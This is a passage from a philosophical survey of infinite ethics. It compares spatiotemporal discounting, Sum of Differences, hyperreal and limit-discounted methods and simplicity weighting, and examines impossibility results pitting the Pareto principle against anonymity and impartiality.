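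Wilkinson accepts that facts about the agent may affect which acts are right. But he finds it absurd that one outcome could become better than another because the person judging them speeds up. Someone who already accepts agent-relative value could treat velocity as part of the agent's point of view. They would then have to accept that firing a rocket engine can change which of two worlds an agent ought to prefer.

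The alternative is to base the weights on something all observers agree about. In flat spacetime, the interval s between two events satisfies

$$s^2 = \Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2 + \Delta z^2 - \Delta t^2,$$

with distances in light years and times in years. Because of the minus sign, distance in time can cancel distance in space. The tongue-in-cheek forum post *Moral relativity* points out that Polaris is 440 light years away, so events there 440 years from now are at an interval of zero and count as much as events here today.

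Worse, the total is infinite. Let τ be the time that passes on a clock travelling at constant speed from the origin to a later event, so that τ² = −s². If value has an even density d and the weight w depends only on τ, the discounted value of everything in the origin's causal future is

$$\int_0^\infty w(\tau)\, d\,\tau^3\, d\tau \;\times\; 4\pi \int_0^\infty \sinh^2\chi \, d\chi.$$

Here χ increases with the speed of the clock. The second integral is infinite no matter how steeply w falls, because a faster clock gets farther from the origin in the same τ, with no limit on how far. Even a cut-off at some maximum τ leaves it infinite, because the region of spacetime within the cut-off has infinite volume. Wilkinson raises the same difficulty for versions of expansionism that use the interval to define their growing regions.

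He fixes this by measuring the interval from a point p in the agent's past and comparing worlds only within the agent's causal future. In flat spacetime, only a finite volume of that future lies within any given interval of p. He expects this to work in most realistic curved spacetimes too, though he doesn't prove it.

A discounter could borrow the idea. If p is a time g before the agent, the weight is exp(−τ/T), and T is much longer than g, the total for the agent's future is about 60πdT⁶/g². This is finite, but halving g quadruples it, and there seems to be no reason to prefer one g to another. Wilkinson avoids the choice by calling one world better than another if it ranks higher for some choice of p and lower for none. A discounter who copied that rule would no longer have a single total to maximise.

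A simpler fix would be for discounters to use the cosmic rest frame for every agent, however fast the agent is moving. This is the state of motion in which the cosmic microwave background looks almost equally warm in every direction, and clocks in that state give a common time since the Big Bang. Using it would settle the disagreements about time. But in the standard cosmological models no place is more central than any other, so the origin in space would still have to be either the agent's own position or an arbitrary point.

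## Can infinite worlds be compared without discounting?

Discounting is meant to give each world a finite total so that the totals can be compared. A simpler approach, which Tarsney and Wilkinson call Sum of Differences, needs no totals. It subtracts the second world's value from the first's at each location and adds up the differences. If the sum is positive, the first world is better, and if it is zero, the two are equally good. A location that exists in only one of the worlds has value 0 in the other.

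In their example, both worlds have an infinite total:

| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| World B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| A minus B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |

The differences add up to 1, so world A is better. This ends the paralysis for any act that affects only finitely many locations. Saving a life improves an infinite world as much as it would improve a finite one.

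A discounter may reach the opposite verdict. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the weighted differences sum to −1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = −1/8, so world B is better. Weights that fall more slowly, such as 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, make A better by 0.71, but any weights that fall with distance will reverse some other comparison.

The reversal doesn't depend on infinity, because it would also happen if only the first three locations existed. A weighted sum agrees with plain addition in every finite world only if all the weights are equal, and infinitely many equal positive weights don't have a finite sum. Discounting must therefore disagree with plain addition in some finite worlds, while Sum of Differences always agrees with it. Ord thinks it is premature to adopt a method that changes how finite worlds are ranked when the problem of ranking infinite worlds may have a technical solution.

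Tarsney and Wilkinson extend their principle to uncertain outcomes. For each location and each value it might have, they multiply the value by the difference in its probability between two acts, then add up the results. If the acts give different probabilities at only finitely many locations, only those locations affect the sum. So a small credence in an infinite universe no longer brings back the paralysis. An act today might alter which brains form by random fluctuation after the stars have died, but an agent has no evidence that it makes any particular brain more likely, so those terms are zero.

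The principle gives no ranking when the sum of the differences in value depends on the order of adding. Suppose one set of institutions would give an endless future population the values 2, 6, 2, 6, …, and another would give them 3, 4, 3, 4, …. The differences are −1, 2, −1, 2, …, which can add up to plus or minus infinity depending on the order. Tarsney and Wilkinson think people may face such choices when they influence humanity's long-run future, since our descendants might be able to create new universes or run endless computations.

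### Pareto against anonymity

Ranking more worlds requires deciding which principles to keep. The Pareto principle ranks one world above another if some locations are better off in it and none is worse off. Impartiality suggests a further principle, unrestricted anonymity, which ranks two worlds as equally good if they contain the same values in a different arrangement.

These principles conflict. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, repeat an example by Hamkins and Montero in which there is one person at each integer level of well-being. If everyone's well-being rises by one unit, the new world is better by the Pareto principle. But there is still exactly one person at each level, so unrestricted anonymity implies that the two worlds are equally good.

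Most theorists keep the Pareto principle and weaken anonymity to finite anonymity, which requires only that swapping the values of finitely many locations leave a world equally good. Sum of Differences satisfies both. But *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* (Basu and Mitra 2003) proves that no rule can satisfy both and also give every infinite stream of values a real-number score, with better streams scoring higher. Economists already knew this for continuous rules, and the paper shows that it holds without continuity too.

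The theorem has a short proof that uses only the values 0 and 1:

1. Number the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For each real number x between 0 and 1, let world A(x) have value 1 at location n if qₙ is less than x, and 0 otherwise.
2. Let B(x) be the same world with its first 0 raised to 1. It is better by the Pareto principle, so there is a gap between the scores of A(x) and B(x).
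3. If y is greater than x, then A(y) is better than B(x). A(y) has a 1 wherever A(x) does and at infinitely many other locations, and at most one swap is needed to move one of these extra 1s to the location that was raised in B(x).
4. The gap for x therefore lies entirely below the gap for y. Each gap contains a fraction that no other gap contains, but there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions. So no such scores exist.

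Because two values are enough for the proof, a ceiling on local value doesn't avoid the theorem.

One could give up the scores and settle for a complete ranking. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) reports that complete rankings satisfying both principles exist, but that proving this requires the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain objects exist without constructing them. Every ranking that satisfies both principles and can be written down explicitly leaves some pairs of worlds unranked. Tarsney and Wilkinson would rather accept these gaps than a ranking that depends on infinitely many unexplained choices.

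Many pairs of infinite worlds may be incomparable. In *Pareto principles in infinite ethics*, Askell (2018) derives "ubiquitous incomparability" from the Pareto principle and three other axioms. One is transitivity, and another is that if one world is at least as good as another, the same holds for any pair of worlds exactly like them in every quality.

Another option is to weaken the Pareto principle. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (Nakamura, 2025) studies rules that evaluate a stream by its long-run average. This gives a numerical score and treats every generation alike, but 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, … both average 1, so helping a single generation doesn't change the score. An agent who used only the average would still be paralysed whenever their acts had finite effects.

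Discounting satisfies the Pareto principle as long as every weight is positive, and it gives a numerical score to every world with bounded values. But it violates finite anonymity. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, moving one unit of value from the first location to the second reduces its contribution from 1/2 to 1/4.

Hong and Russell point out that this unfairness lets a small benefit to one person outweigh a much larger benefit to each of infinitely many others. Under the same weights, giving the first person 0.001 units adds 0.0005 to the total, while giving a full unit to everyone from the twelfth person onwards adds only about 0.00049.

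### Growing regions and infinite numbers

Expansionism can fill some of the gaps, because it ranks one world above another if its total value remains higher as the region considered expands. If the people under the two sets of institutions stand in a row, the first 2N people have a total of 8N in the world 2, 6, 2, 6, … and 7N in the other, so expansionism ranks the first world higher.

The drawback is that arrangement can matter even when it affects nobody. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith imagines an endless line of happy planets that never interact. If someone moves them from 10 light years apart to 9, there are about R/45 more happy planets within a distance R in both directions. This number grows without limit as R increases, so moving the planets would be worth adding any finite number of planets full of suffering.

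Discounting by distance has a milder version of this problem. Moving the planets closer together would raise the discounted total by about 11%, so it could offset only a limited amount of suffering.

An expansionist could reply that value belongs to regions of space and time, not to people. A 1995 example by the philosopher James Cain shows why this choice matters. Infinitely many immortal people start out happy, and a sphere of suffering expands among them forever. At every moment only finitely many people are suffering, yet each person is happy for a finite time and then suffers for eternity. Tarsney and Wilkinson explain that no theory can satisfy the Pareto principle both for people and for positions in spacetime.

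Ord uses the same hyperreal method as Bostrom. The method satisfies both the Pareto principle and finite anonymity, and Basu and Mitra's theorem doesn't apply to it because its scores aren't real numbers.

However, some scores depend on an arbitrary choice. For 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, the running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. To turn them into one number, Ord needs an ultrafilter, a rule that decides which infinite sets of positions in the sequence count as large. The value is ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd positions count as large and −ω/2 if the even positions do, where ω is the infinite number for 1 + 1 + 1 + …. Ord treats a claim as settled only if it holds for every ultrafilter, which leaves some worlds unranked.

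He also acknowledges that the lack of a privileged origin in space is a problem for the method. The problem is less serious than it is for discounting, because the choice of origin can matter only when two worlds differ at infinitely many locations. It makes no difference when an act has only finite effects. In the earlier example, every sufficiently large region contains both towns, so saving seven people is better than saving one wherever the agent is.

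### Letting the discounting fade away

Jonsson and Voorneveld use discounting without permanently giving anyone a lower weight. In limit-discounted utilitarianism, one takes the discounted difference between two streams of value, u and v, and lets the discounting shrink towards zero. The first stream is at least as good if

$$\liminf_{\delta \to 1^-} \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \delta^{t-1}(u_t-v_t) \ge 0.$$

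Here δ is the weight of each period relative to the one before. The limit inferior, the lowest level to which the sum keeps returning, is used because the sum may keep oscillating as δ approaches 1.

The streams 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … differ by 1, −1, 1, −1, …, and the discounted sum of these differences is 1/(1 + δ). This is about 0.526 when δ is 0.9 and about 0.503 when δ is 0.99, and it approaches 1/2 as δ approaches 1. So the first stream is better, although Sum of Differences can't rank the pair.

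Some older economic criteria, which compare running totals, also rank the first stream higher. But if the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … arrives one period late and an extra first generation receives c as compensation, those criteria can't rank the delayed stream against the original for any c between 0 and 1. Under the new method, the two streams are equally good if c is 1/2, the original stream's average value.

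Swapping the values of two generations doesn't affect the ranking, because their weights become equal in the limit. In a finite world, the limit is the undiscounted sum. The method therefore avoids discounting's main faults, but unlike discounting, it doesn't guarantee a score for every bounded stream. Jonsson and Voorneveld construct a stream whose discounted sum keeps moving between 0.75 and 1 as δ approaches 1. Their method can't compare this stream with a world whose only value is 0.9 in the first period.

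A spatial version would still need an origin. Suppose everyone to the right of a certain point has a value of 1, everyone to the left has −1, and the person at that point has 0. As the discount rate approaches zero, the discounted total approaches 10 for an agent five places to the right of the point and −10 for an agent five places to the left.

### Weighting by simplicity

Simplicity weighting gives more weight to locations with shorter descriptions, rather than to those closer to the agent, and the weights still have a finite sum. For example, a location that takes b bits to describe might have a weight of 1/2ᵇ. Carlsmith illustrates the idea with an endless row of numbered rooms, where four rooms of happy people can outweigh infinitely many rooms of miserable ones.

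One simple code describes room 1 in 1 bit, rooms 2 and 3 in 3 bits each, rooms 4 to 7 in 5 bits each, and so on. The weights add up to 1. If the people in the first four rooms have a value of 1 and everyone else has a value of −1, the happy people count for about 0.78 of the total weight and the miserable people for about 0.22. But if the happy people swap places with the people in rooms 1000 to 1003, they count for only about 0.000008.

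Agents who use the same code agree about these totals wherever they are, which improves on discounting from the agent's position. But the choice of code is now arbitrary, and a short room number seems no better a reason to care about someone than a short distance. The swap also shows that simplicity weighting violates finite anonymity.

### Should impartiality give way?

Russell argues that impartiality has serious costs of its own once risk is involved. In his main case, a hazardous material threatens two planets. If an agent leaves it alone, it will eventually decay and make people on both planets suffer. If the agent buries it, only one planet, chosen at random, will be affected, but the suffering will come later and last longer. The first few possibilities are:

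| Probability | If left alone | If buried |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Generation 1 suffers on both planets | Generations 2–3 suffer on one planet |
| 2/9 | Generations 2–3 suffer on both | Generations 4–7 suffer on one |
| 4/27 | Generations 4–7 suffer on both | Generations 8–15 suffer on one |

If every generation is the same size, the same number of people suffer either way in each row. An impartial agent should therefore think that burying the material is sure to turn out no better. But burying it lowers everyone's risk. The first generation's risk falls from 1/3 to zero, the risk for generations 2 and 3 falls from 2/9 to 1/6, and every later generation's risk also falls by a quarter. So impartiality conflicts with two other plausible principles: that an option is as good as another if it is sure to turn out just as well, and that lowering everyone's risk makes things better.

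Discounting avoids the conflict. The expected discounted harm is the sum of each person's risk multiplied by their weight, so lowering every risk lowers the sum as long as the weights are positive. The outcomes in each row are also no longer equally bad, because later suffering counts for less.

Tarsney and Wilkinson's principle for uncertain outcomes also favours burying the material, because it adds up the reductions in each person's risk. Sum of Differences ranks the outcomes in each row as equally good, so the principle isn't neutral between these two ways of reasoning in this case, although Tarsney and Wilkinson describe it as neutral.

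Rejecting the principle about everyone's risk would preserve impartiality, but Russell thinks it creates further problems. Suppose two planets each have their own material to bury. Burying the material on either planet lowers the probability of every possible amount of suffering there. But if both planets bury theirs, an impartial agent may have to conclude that nothing has improved, even though neither planet affected the other. Judging an act could then require knowing what happens in parts of the universe that the act can't affect.

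He also argues that impartiality makes it hard to avoid preferring a tiny chance of an endless utopia to a guaranteed utopia lasting a trillion trillion years. Discounting can avoid this preference because it gives even the endless utopia a finite value. This counts in favour of discounting by Bostrom's own criteria, which include avoiding fanaticism.

Hong and Russell prove a more general version of the conflict, without assuming that well-being can be measured in numbers. They find four kinds of consistent response, all radical. One is discounting, which they say "seems wildly unfair". Bostrom's hyperreal method violates the principle that an option is better if it is sure to turn out better, and they consider this a devastating problem. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality*, a 2026 paper in *Noûs*, reaches the related conclusion that a rational agent who wants only what is best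 for each of infinitely many people must care about some more than others, and that value must therefore be agent-relative.

Russell doesn't claim to know that impartiality is false. He suggests that the discount might be tiny, and that there might be no precise fact about which discount function is correct. If so, perhaps neither of two people who live very far apart definitely counts for less than the other.

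These arguments make discounting more defensible, but they don't show that it is the response with the fewest drawbacks. In Russell's case, the expected number of sufferers is infinite, and the conflict would disappear if there were a known limit on how long the suffering could last. Someone could therefore restrict the principle about everyone's risk to cases with finite expectations without changing any ordinary decisions. Giving up impartiality would change ordinary decisions, though only very slightly if the discount were tiny.

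Enright's 2025 undergraduate dissertation, which he introduces in *My Dissertation*, defends discounting more directly. Its thesis is that consequentialism makes sense in infinite worlds only if we give up true impartiality between locations. He calls this view extremely unpopular. When he asks himself whether he really believes it, he replies that a lot of philosophy involves finding a niche position that nobody has argued for.

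His argument starts from the intuition that the order in which benefits occur can't affect how much they matter. He thinks this intuition is why discounting looks wrong in finite worlds, but that every theory of infinite worlds already depends on order. If so, critics can't fault discounting for depending on order too.

The premise isn't true of Sum of Differences, which ranks two worlds only when the sum comes out the same in every order. More ambitious methods, such as expansionism, the hyperreal method and limit-discounted utilitarianism, do depend on order, but all three let two people swap places without changing a world's value. Someone can accept that an infinite rearrangement can matter without thinking that one stranger counts for less than another. Even if Enright's argument succeeded, it would support simplicity weighting as much as discounting by distance, because he takes no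 position on what the weights should depend on.
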